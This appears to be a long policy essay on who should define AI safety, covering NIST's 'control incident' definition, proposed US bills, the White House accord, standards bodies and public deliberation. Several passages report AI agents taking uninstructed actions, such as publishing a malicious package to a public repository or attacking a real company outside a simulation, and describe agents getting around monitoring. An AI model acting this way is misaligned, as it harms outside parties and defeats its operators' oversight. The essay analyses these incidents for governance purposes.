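The term "SI control incident" comes from the practices that CAISSI published in October 2026 with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). NIST, NSA and CISA define it as an event in which AI agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise their operator's policies, controls or security measures. These policies, controls and measures can be implicit, and can be limits on the task or arrangements for human oversight. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to take it. An event that falls short of an incident but creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of one is a near-miss.

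An agent that obeys malicious instructions hidden in a web page has not caused a control incident, because an attacker directed it. A control incident need not involve hacking. For example, an agent could make unauthorised payments or move machinery it should not touch. The three agencies explain that the AI system is the source of the problem in a control incident, while a computer system or its information is the target in a cybersecurity incident. The same event can be both a control incident and a cybersecurity incident.

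Anthropic's 2026 incidents are a good test of the definition. Claude Mythos 5 had no explicit limits on where to look, but a public software repository was clearly outside its exercise. The model broke an implicit limit by publishing a malicious package there, so this was a control incident. The Claude Opus 4.7 case is less clear, because the model attacked a real company with the same name as its assigned target. It probably also qualifies, since Anthropic meant the model to stay inside the simulation, although one could argue that the model was following instructions.

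NIST's definition is much wider than SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident. The break-ins by Anthropic's models probably did not meet SB 53's definition. A control incident does not have to affect anyone outside the company. In the invented Heron example, the three breaches that the company's monitoring missed would be control incidents. The 12 attempts it stopped would be near-misses if the monitoring acted before the agent got around a control, and incidents if it acted afterwards.

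A definition this wide needs a way to separate trivial events from serious ones, but the agencies have left a scoring system for future work. Until they produce one, each company decides which incidents deserve a full response. The ten recommended practices are more concrete and include telling agents exactly what a task covers, restricting their network access to an approved list where possible, keeping a way to shut them down quickly, and notifying the government and affected parties when something goes wrong. The first two address the unlimited instructions and unintended internet connection that were present when Anthropic's models went wrong.

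The draft vocabulary that followed in November covers attacks on AI systems. NIST classifies them by the type of machine learning, the stage of the system's life, and the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge. In data poisoning, for example, someone tampers with the examples a model learns from. Defending against such attacks is security in Khlaaf's terms, because it protects the system from the world. Help with a weapon would not normally belong in this vocabulary, since the person asking for it is using the model and not necessarily attacking it. The draft is open for comment until 18 December, so its terms may still change.

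### What remains undefined

None of these current NIST texts defines AI safety as a whole. The 2023 framework defines a safe system, the October practices define a control incident, the November draft names attacks, and another November draft, SP 2400-801, is about measuring uplift. Someone could build most of a definition in levels from these parts, but NIST has not done so.

AI 600-1 covers chatbot replies that encourage self-harm under one of its twelve risks. Nothing in CAISI's mission statement or its autumn publications continues that work. A chatbot that encourages a user's despair has usually not escaped its operator's control or been attacked. NIST has therefore published a reason to regard such replies as unsafe, but its AI centre has no current programme to work out how to test for them.

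### NIST's strengths and limits as a definer

NIST's main qualification is its skill in measurement. A definition that uses rates or ratios is only as reliable as the test used to measure them, and a study as small as the one in the Heron example can pass a model that should fail. NIST has published work on the statistics of language-model evaluations and on how to monitor AI systems after release, and has tested models jointly with the UK's institute. Its centre has also evaluated Chinese open-weight models. Few other bodies have both this experience and agreements with several leading developers.

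Anyone can comment on a NIST draft. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that NIST's *Cybersecurity AI Profile* (2025), a preliminary draft, had more than 6,500 contributors over a year. Some practitioners still found gaps, and one pointed out that the draft had no guidance for systems in which one AI directs another. An open process lets NIST receive such complaints while it can still change the text.

NIST does not always follow the comments it receives, however. In February 2024 the Future of Life Institute's *FLI Response to NIST* (2024) asked the agency to set criteria for tolerable risk and minimum red lines at which a project must stop. AI 600-1 came out five months later and still left risk tolerance to the organisation using it. The institute could put its objection on the public record through the comment process, but it had no vote on the final document.

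People already use NIST's terms widely. NIST (2025) linked to Japanese and Arabic translations of the framework and to a State Department profile on AI and human rights. FINOS's *NIST AI 600-1*, part of an industry governance framework, refers to the twelve risks by NIST's numbering. Wide use is a practical advantage, because companies and auditors can more easily adopt a definition they already know. It is weaker evidence of quality, since users can easily accept a text that leaves the hardest decision to them.

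The most serious doubt about NIST is its exposure to political direction. Within three years, its AI centre lost the word "safety" from its name, and NIST itself received instructions to delete subjects from the framework and rename its field. Direction has come from both parties, since AI 600-1 was also the result of a presidential order. An elected government may reasonably set an agency's priorities, but a developer planning tests several years ahead needs a definition that will outlast an election. A foreign regulator may also hesitate to rely on a centre with an official duty to help ensure "U.S. dominance" of international standards.

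One good defense of NIST is that its existing technical texts have been more stable than its labels. The framework was still at version 1.0 more than a year after the order to revise it, and its wording for "safe" comes from an international document that no president can amend. This defense is less convincing for new work, because political direction also determines which subjects NIST takes up, and self-harm has no obvious place in a mission built around national security.

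The government can also assign the job of defining terms to an agency other than NIST. heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else* describes an earlier order under which the NSA will use a secret benchmark to decide which models count as frontier models. Secrecy may stop developers from training models to the test, but it also prevents outsiders from pointing out that the test is wrong. The main benefit of NIST's procedure is that it lets outsiders do this.

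Limited resources are a problem for any agency that has to keep up with models released every few weeks. In 2024, NAIAC called for substantial funding, through NIST and other bodies, to measure AI's risks. NIST partly makes up for its small staff by relying on outside researchers. Four of the five people who wrote its 2019 draft on attacks worked at MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, and a Northeastern University researcher was a lead author of later versions. Outside help is easier to find for subjects that already interest computer scientists. To test models' replies about self-harm, NIST would need clinicians, and it would probably have to pay them.

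NIST cannot punish a company that ignores its guidance. The Future of Life Institute argued that the country could not rely on AI companies to regulate themselves, and proposed that NIST inspect their systems and certify those that comply. Certification would give companies a reason to follow the guidance without making NIST a regulator. On the other hand, developers may show more to an agency that cannot fine them, and contracts, statutes and courts can put pressure on companies where NIST cannot. That pressure is uneven, however, and a company that sells nothing to the government and has not yet hurt anyone may face none.

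The hardest limit to get around is NIST's lack of a mandate to decide which risks are tolerable. The Future of Life Institute pointed out that a developer can therefore identify a large risk, document it, declare it acceptable and remain in compliance, even if the people exposed to it would disagree. Under the engineers' definition, such a developer has not shown that its system is safe, because tolerable risk depends on society's values, not the company's.

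NIST can fairly answer that specialists in measurement have no special authority over society's values. It says that laws and regulations can influence risk tolerance, and it tells organisations to follow any existing rules. If a legislature set a maximum rate of dangerous replies to people in crisis, NIST could work out how many conversations a tester needs and who should score them. For most AI harms, no legislature has set such a limit, so NIST's framework leaves the choice to the developer.

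## Who should write the definition

"Defining safety" involves four jobs: defining the terms, measuring risk, deciding how much risk to tolerate, and enforcing the result. People who argue about which body should define AI safety often have different jobs in mind.

### Four jobs

At the self-harm level, the jobs look like this.

| Job | Question to answer | What it mainly needs |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing terms | What is a dangerous reply? | Technical skill for the wording, public authority for which harms count |
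| Designing measurements | How many conversations do testers need, and who scores them? | Technical skill |
| Deciding what is tolerable | How many dangerous replies are too many? | Public authority, informed by the measurements |
| Enforcing the result | Who can delay a release or fine the company? | Legal authority, and inspectors who understand the tests |

Technical skill cannot settle what is tolerable. In a hypothetical case, a company can set its crisis filter to one of two strengths. In 10,000 conversations, the weaker setting lets through 10 dangerous replies and wrongly turns away 50 people who wanted help. The stronger setting lets through 2 dangerous replies and turns away 900 people. The stronger setting therefore prevents eight dangerous replies and turns away 850 more people, or about 106 for every reply prevented. Statisticians can check these figures, and clinicians can estimate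 what happens to the people turned away. But whether the stronger setting is better depends on how much weight each kind of failure deserves, and a statistician's opinion on that counts for no more than anyone else's.

The jobs overlap, so a technical choice can change how much risk is tolerated without anyone noticing. For example, the unfiltered Heron model passed or failed the cyber level depending on which tools the comparison group had. A testing body that picked the most lenient comparison without disclosing it would have raised the tolerable risk, even if a legislature had set the limit. Testers should therefore publish such choices and let whoever sets the limit overrule them.

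### Whose terms?

In a 2023 *Science* editorial, *AI safety on whose terms?*, Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson argued that the field's dominant technical agenda was inadequate because the dangers of an AI system also depend on the people and institutions around it. They thought no group of experts, especially technologists, should decide alone which risks count, which harms matter and which values a safe system should follow.

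This is a good argument about which harms to include and how much risk to tolerate. It is much weaker for measurement, because the number of conversations needed to rule out a failure rate of one in 1,000 doesn't depend on a vote. Lazar and Nelson objected to experts deciding alone, so their objection still leaves experts a substantial role.

Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, an American research organisation, apply a similar argument to risk thresholds in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025). During the Cold War, the first risk analyses of nuclear systems established thresholds that engineers still use for safety-critical and military equipment. Governments have not agreed on thresholds for AI, although Khlaaf and Myers West think that deciding how much harm to human life is acceptable requires democratic deliberation. AI companies and safety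 organisations have set their own thresholds instead, which Khlaaf and Myers West argue are distorted by talk of an arms race and speculation about extinction. They call this "safety revisionism", in which vague new terms replace established safety methods and make it easier to adopt AI for military use at a lower standard.

Their account of who currently decides is largely right, because developers do set their own thresholds. Their claim about the direction of the distortion is less certain, because fear of losing a race gives a company a reason to accept more risk, but fear of extinction should make it accept less. The nuclear precedent also fits poorly with the case for democratic deliberation, since experts and officials did much of that early work with little public involvement. It shows that a society can have firm thresholds, but not that the public must set them.

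### Six candidates

The table rates six possible authors of a definition. Independence here means independence both from AI companies and from the politicians in office.

| Candidate | Competence | Independence | Legitimacy | Speed | Power to enforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legislatures | Low on testing | Moderate, since companies lobby them | High | Slow | High |
| Developers | High | Low | Low | Fast | High over their own models, none over others' |
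| Industry self-regulatory body | High | Low | Low, unless a public regulator approves its rules | Fairly fast | Over members only |
| Government AI institutes | High | High from companies, low from ministers | Indirect, through ministers | Fairly fast | Usually none |
| International standards bodies | High | Moderate, since companies supply many of the experts | Moderate | Slow | None, unless a law relies on their texts |
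| Affected public | High on the harm, low on testing | High | High, if the participants are representative | Slow | None |

No candidate does well in every column, but the weaknesses differ enough for some bodies to make up for others.

### Legislatures

Only a legislature can create a new legal duty, and voters can remove its members if they dislike the result. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) identifies three serious proposals on frontier AI in the US Congress in December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

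Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Both bills would rely on independent organisations to test models. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican and two Democratic sponsors in the House, would instead place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before the companies use them internally or release them. Developers would be liable if their models took unintended actions against other people, as happened in Anthropic's 2026 incidents.

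The SAFE AI Act's main weakness is that most of it would take effect slowly. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost as soon as it passed, but Hashim and colleagues note that most of its other measures would take 18 months to start. In AISI's hacking tests, models improved dramatically in less than nine months.

The SAFE AI Act would also have Congress delegate the hardest job, deciding how much danger is acceptable. The government would write the safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Some delegation is sensible, because legislators cannot revise a technical limit every month. But they can still vote on how severe a harm must be to matter, as California's legislators did when they chose 50 deaths or serious injuries.

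### Developers

Developers know their models best and can act on a problem the same day. Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity tests as soon as it found the first suspicious runs, and no legislature could have ordered that in time. Only OpenAI had the records to estimate how many ChatGPT users showed signs of suicidal planning.

A company that sets its own limit on tolerable risk benefits from setting it high, while other people bear the harm. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have all published fuller safety frameworks as legal deadlines approach. The frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and a clear statement of who decides. Without a numerical threshold, a company can decide what risk is tolerable after it has seen the test results.

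In September 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and a coalition of other groups asked the Senate to let the government, "not AI companies", set binding safety standards and to make independent audits mandatory. The public seems to share their distrust of AI companies. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 74% of Americans did not trust the companies' leaders.

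Some developers no longer ask to define safety alone. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) calls for governments to set the safety standards and to require government testing of the most advanced models before release. Microsoft also wants governments to build on existing industry practices and involve industry experts from the start. Companies would then lose control over the limit but keep a lot of influence over the measurements. That division is reasonable if outsiders can inspect the measurements, because the choice of comparison group can greatly affect whether a model is judged safe.

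### The White House accord and self-regulation

An industry body could pool the developers' expertise and hold every member to the same rule, so that no company loses business by being careful. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and executives of six companies signed on 29 September 2026, is a step in this direction. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI (the White House's later announcements name SpaceX). Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checks in the two-page text:

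1. internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use
2. a separate internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator
4. an independent committee of the company's board, which receives reports from all the others.

The risks named in the first layer are cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and models that hack or enter systems in unintended ways. These correspond closely to the cyber, weapons and control levels. Self-harm and discrimination are not included. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, which makes them responsible for defining terms and designing measurements. They set no common level of tolerable risk, and no public body can penalise a company that breaks its commitments. Trump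 called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

A White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, is putting the accord into practice. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission lead it. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, and to dates in January 2027 for minimum standards for internal controls and for board reviews. The dates are fast for government, but the auditors will be in place before the standards they are supposed to check companies against. Until January, an auditor can confirm that a company keeps its own promises, but has no common rule for judging whether those promises are good enough.

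Finding competent auditors may be harder than meeting the deadline. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) found that even the best outside assessments of AI lack practices standard in other industries, such as extensive use of a company's non-public information. It recommends that auditors examine the whole organisation, including how it uses models internally and makes safety decisions. It also proposes a scale of assurance levels so that readers know how much an audit can establish. A company could satisfy the accord's wording with a much shallower audit.

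The accord may lead to a permanent industry regulator. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, may permit industry leaders to set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. Clayton used to chair the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees one such organisation, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA writes rules for American brokers, inspects them, and can fine or expel them from the business.

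FINRA is a good precedent for self-regulation backed by law and government oversight, but not for self-regulation alone. Most brokers who deal with the public have to belong to it by law, and the Securities and Exchange Commission reviews its rules and can overturn its penalties. An AI company could leave a purely voluntary body whenever membership became expensive, and developers such as Moonshot AI in China would never have to join. If Congress made membership compulsory and a public regulator approved the limits, an industry body could do the technical work well. It still should not choose the limits itself, because its members would have to pay to meet strict limits, while other people would suffer most of the harm if the limits were too lax.

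### Government AI institutes

Government institutes can hire specialist testers, use secret information about weapons and judge a model without having a financial stake in it. The UK's institute, for example, consulted the National Cyber Security Centre when building its simulated networks, which a private tester might have struggled to do.

The weakness of government AI safety institutes is that they depend on ministers. Ministers founded the UK's AI Safety Institute without legislation, so they could change its work by announcement. In 2025 it became the AI Security Institute and stopped focusing on bias, and Parliament did not have to vote. The government was entitled to make this choice, and a narrower remit may have helped the institute's technical work. But the broad definition of AI safety the government published in 2023 stayed in official use throughout. A body that chooses the tests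 can therefore narrow what safety means in practice without changing the written definition.

Some government definitions are not public. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the White House had not released its voluntary framework for testing frontier models, finalised in August 2026. Governments have good reasons to keep some test questions about weapons secret, but less reason to hide which harms the tests cover or who decides that a model has failed. Without that information, outsiders cannot object that a harm is missing.

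Ministers may also disagree among themselves. In *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*, Curi (2026) describes the task force's job as reconciling "fiercely divided Cabinet factions". If an institute takes instructions from such a group, its definition could change with the balance of power inside the government, even without an election.

### European standards for the AI Act

International standards bodies are good at wording requirements so that assessors in different countries apply them the same way. The EU relies on this skill for its AI Act. In 2023 the European Commission asked two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards for high-risk systems such as hiring tools. The subjects include risk management, data quality, human oversight and accuracy. Once the EU officially accepts such a standard, regulators presume that a company following it complies with the matching part of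 the Act. Following the standard is voluntary, but a company that doesn't must prove compliance another way.

The work missed its original deadline of April 2025. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted emergency measures to have the main standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. One measure allowed them to publish a draft after a successful first vote of their national members, without the usual second vote. Another let small groups of experts finish drafts that were far behind schedule. The EU postponed many of the rules for high-risk systems until December 2027, partly because of the delay. If the standards are ready on the revised timetable, companies will have about a year to adopt them before the rules apply.

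The bodies removed the second vote to save months, but this made the process less legitimate because people who missed the first vote lost another chance to object. Even the ordinary procedure favours those who can pay someone to sit on a committee for years, which a large software company can do much more easily than a group of welfare claimants.

Standards for high-risk systems can also require decisions about equality, which engineers did not face with valves and helmets. A committee can specify how to compare a hiring tool's error rates between men and women, but most people would expect a parliament or court to decide how large a difference is acceptable. ISO/IEC's definition of tolerable risk refers to the current values of society, and a standards committee is not a reliable source on those.

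### The affected public

People affected by a system often discover failures its developers missed. Filters for toxic language worked badly for speakers of African American English, who could have noticed the problem without any training in machine learning. Affected people also bear the risk, so they have the best claim to a say in how much is tolerable.

Ordinary people can contribute to fairly technical work. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. Anthropic trained an experimental model on the principles that won broad support. In tests, this model was less biased than one trained on the company's own principles and about equally good at language and mathematics. This suggests that public input need not make a model worse. However, Anthropic organised the exercise and remained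 free to ignore the result, so the public had only as much influence as the company chose to give it.

Opinion polls are a poor substitute for deliberation. In the Quinnipiac poll, 91% of Americans wanted the country to establish safety guardrails for AI, a majority so large that it must include people worried about very different harms. The poll cannot show whether they would accept one dangerous reply in 1,000 conversations or in 10,000, or how many people they would let a filter turn away. In deliberation, participants see the figures, question experts and have to choose between the options.

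Organised groups can speak for part of the public, though they have their own priorities. The coalition that wrote to the Senate included Americans for Responsible Innovation, Consumer Reports and Common Sense Media, which campaigns on children's use of media. Its minimum demands concerned catastrophic risks from frontier AI. It listed extra safety requirements for children's chatbots among other measures that also "deserve Congress's attention". A coalition that wants a short list of demands may set aside a harm that many of its supporters care about most.

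### Senator Kelly's hazard levels

Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, released the proposal *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* on 17 November 2026, according to Targeted News Service. It would share the jobs among several public bodies. Kelly objects that companies currently decide for themselves which models are dangerous and how much protection is enough.

NIST and its partners, including defence and intelligence agencies, would test their hazard levels for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control against real incidents. They would publish the levels within six months, with a plan for implementing them. Kelly bases the federal examiners inside the companies on those who oversee large banks and nuclear power plants, and would give them full access to models and facilities. For military AI, Kelly adds documented risk assessments and independent testing before use, with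 penalties for companies that knowingly conceal serious risks.

The plan has advantages over the White House accord. A company could not choose its own thresholds, and the examiners would see non-public information that outside assessors usually lack. The agencies could combine NIST's skill in measurement with secret knowledge about weapons. Kelly also argues that without a common scale, regulators have nothing to enforce and courts have less basis for deciding who is liable.

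His precedents for the scale are less suitable for AI than they look. The Department of Energy classifies nuclear facilities largely by how much radioactive material they hold, and biosafety levels depend mainly on what a laboratory does with a known pathogen. Both are fairly stable, but an AI model's hazard can change when a company connects it to the internet or gives it new tools, or when someone removes its safeguards. Examiners would therefore have to assign a level to each use of the model and revise it often.

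Six months may also be too short. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), commenting in June on a different federal framework, warned that the necessary evaluation methods, measures of loss of control and certified assessors did not yet exist and would take several years to develop. The agencies could probably publish a first scale for weapons and cyberattacks on time, because testers have measured those for a while, but the control level would rest on much less evidence.

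The definition is deliberately narrow. Kelly excludes content moderation and business decisions from the examiners' work, which should protect the plan from the political quarrels that damaged the word "safety" in 2025. The definition would also leave the self-harm level, discrimination and privacy to others. His outline does not stop states from regulating these harms. But a company with a good federal rating under a "safety and security framework" might well advertise its chatbot as safe, even though no examiner had checked how it answers people in crisis.

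In October another Democratic senator, Maria Cantwell, published six principles for governing AI with a wider scope, covering catastrophic risks "and other AI harms", according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026). The two plans differ on which harms the federal government should address as part of safe and secure AI.

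Kelly's outline also gives the public no role in deciding how much risk each level allows. The agencies would decide that when they chose the safeguards. Congress could correct this fairly easily by setting the tolerable level of risk for each class of harm itself, or by requiring the agencies to publish their proposed limits, take comments and explain their responses before the limits take effect.

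### The objection that deliberation is slow

Developers release new models every few months or faster, and agents have already broken into real companies' systems. Someone who accepts all of Khlaaf and Myers West's argument about democracy could still object that the public cannot finish deliberating before the next dangerous release, and that tests are needed now. OpenAI takes a similar position in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. It wants governments to establish safeguards that already have wide support, learn from experience, and strengthen the rules as models improve.

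Britain's experience with nuclear power shows how slow deliberation can be. A public inquiry into the proposed Sizewell B nuclear power station held 340 days of hearings between 1983 and 1985. Its inspector, Frank Layfield, recommended that the safety regulator publish guidance on how much risk was tolerable. The regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, did so in 1988. It suggested that a large industrial plant should not expose any member of the public to more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of death a year, and that a chance of 1 in a million was broadly acceptable. The guidance came five years after the first hearing, which is longer than the time between ChatGPT's release and December 2026.

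However, the regulator did not need a new inquiry into tolerable risk for every reactor, and it later extended the same approach to other industries. Similarly, a society has to set a limit on dangerous replies once for each class of harm and revise it occasionally, while testers have to measure every new model. The speed of AI development is therefore a strong reason to let technical bodies design tests without waiting for a public debate, but a weaker reason to leave the public out of setting the limits.

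Tests are useful even before anyone has agreed on a limit. If a regulator knows that one chatbot gives 30 dangerous replies in 10,000 conversations and another gives 3, it can warn the public and ask the first company why its rate is ten times as high. The results also improve the deliberation, because people can argue about measured rates instead of imagined ones.

Until a public body sets a limit on tolerable risk, companies rely on their own judgement. Each time a company releases a model, it accepts some risk on behalf of other people, whether or not it has written down a number. A temporary limit is the practical alternative. A regulator could set a cautious maximum within weeks, publish its reasons, and have the limit expire after perhaps two years. A legislature would have to confirm or replace it by then, after hearing from the people at risk. The temporary limit might be wrong, and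 companies would lobby to keep it if it were generous, but somebody accountable to voters would at least have to review it.
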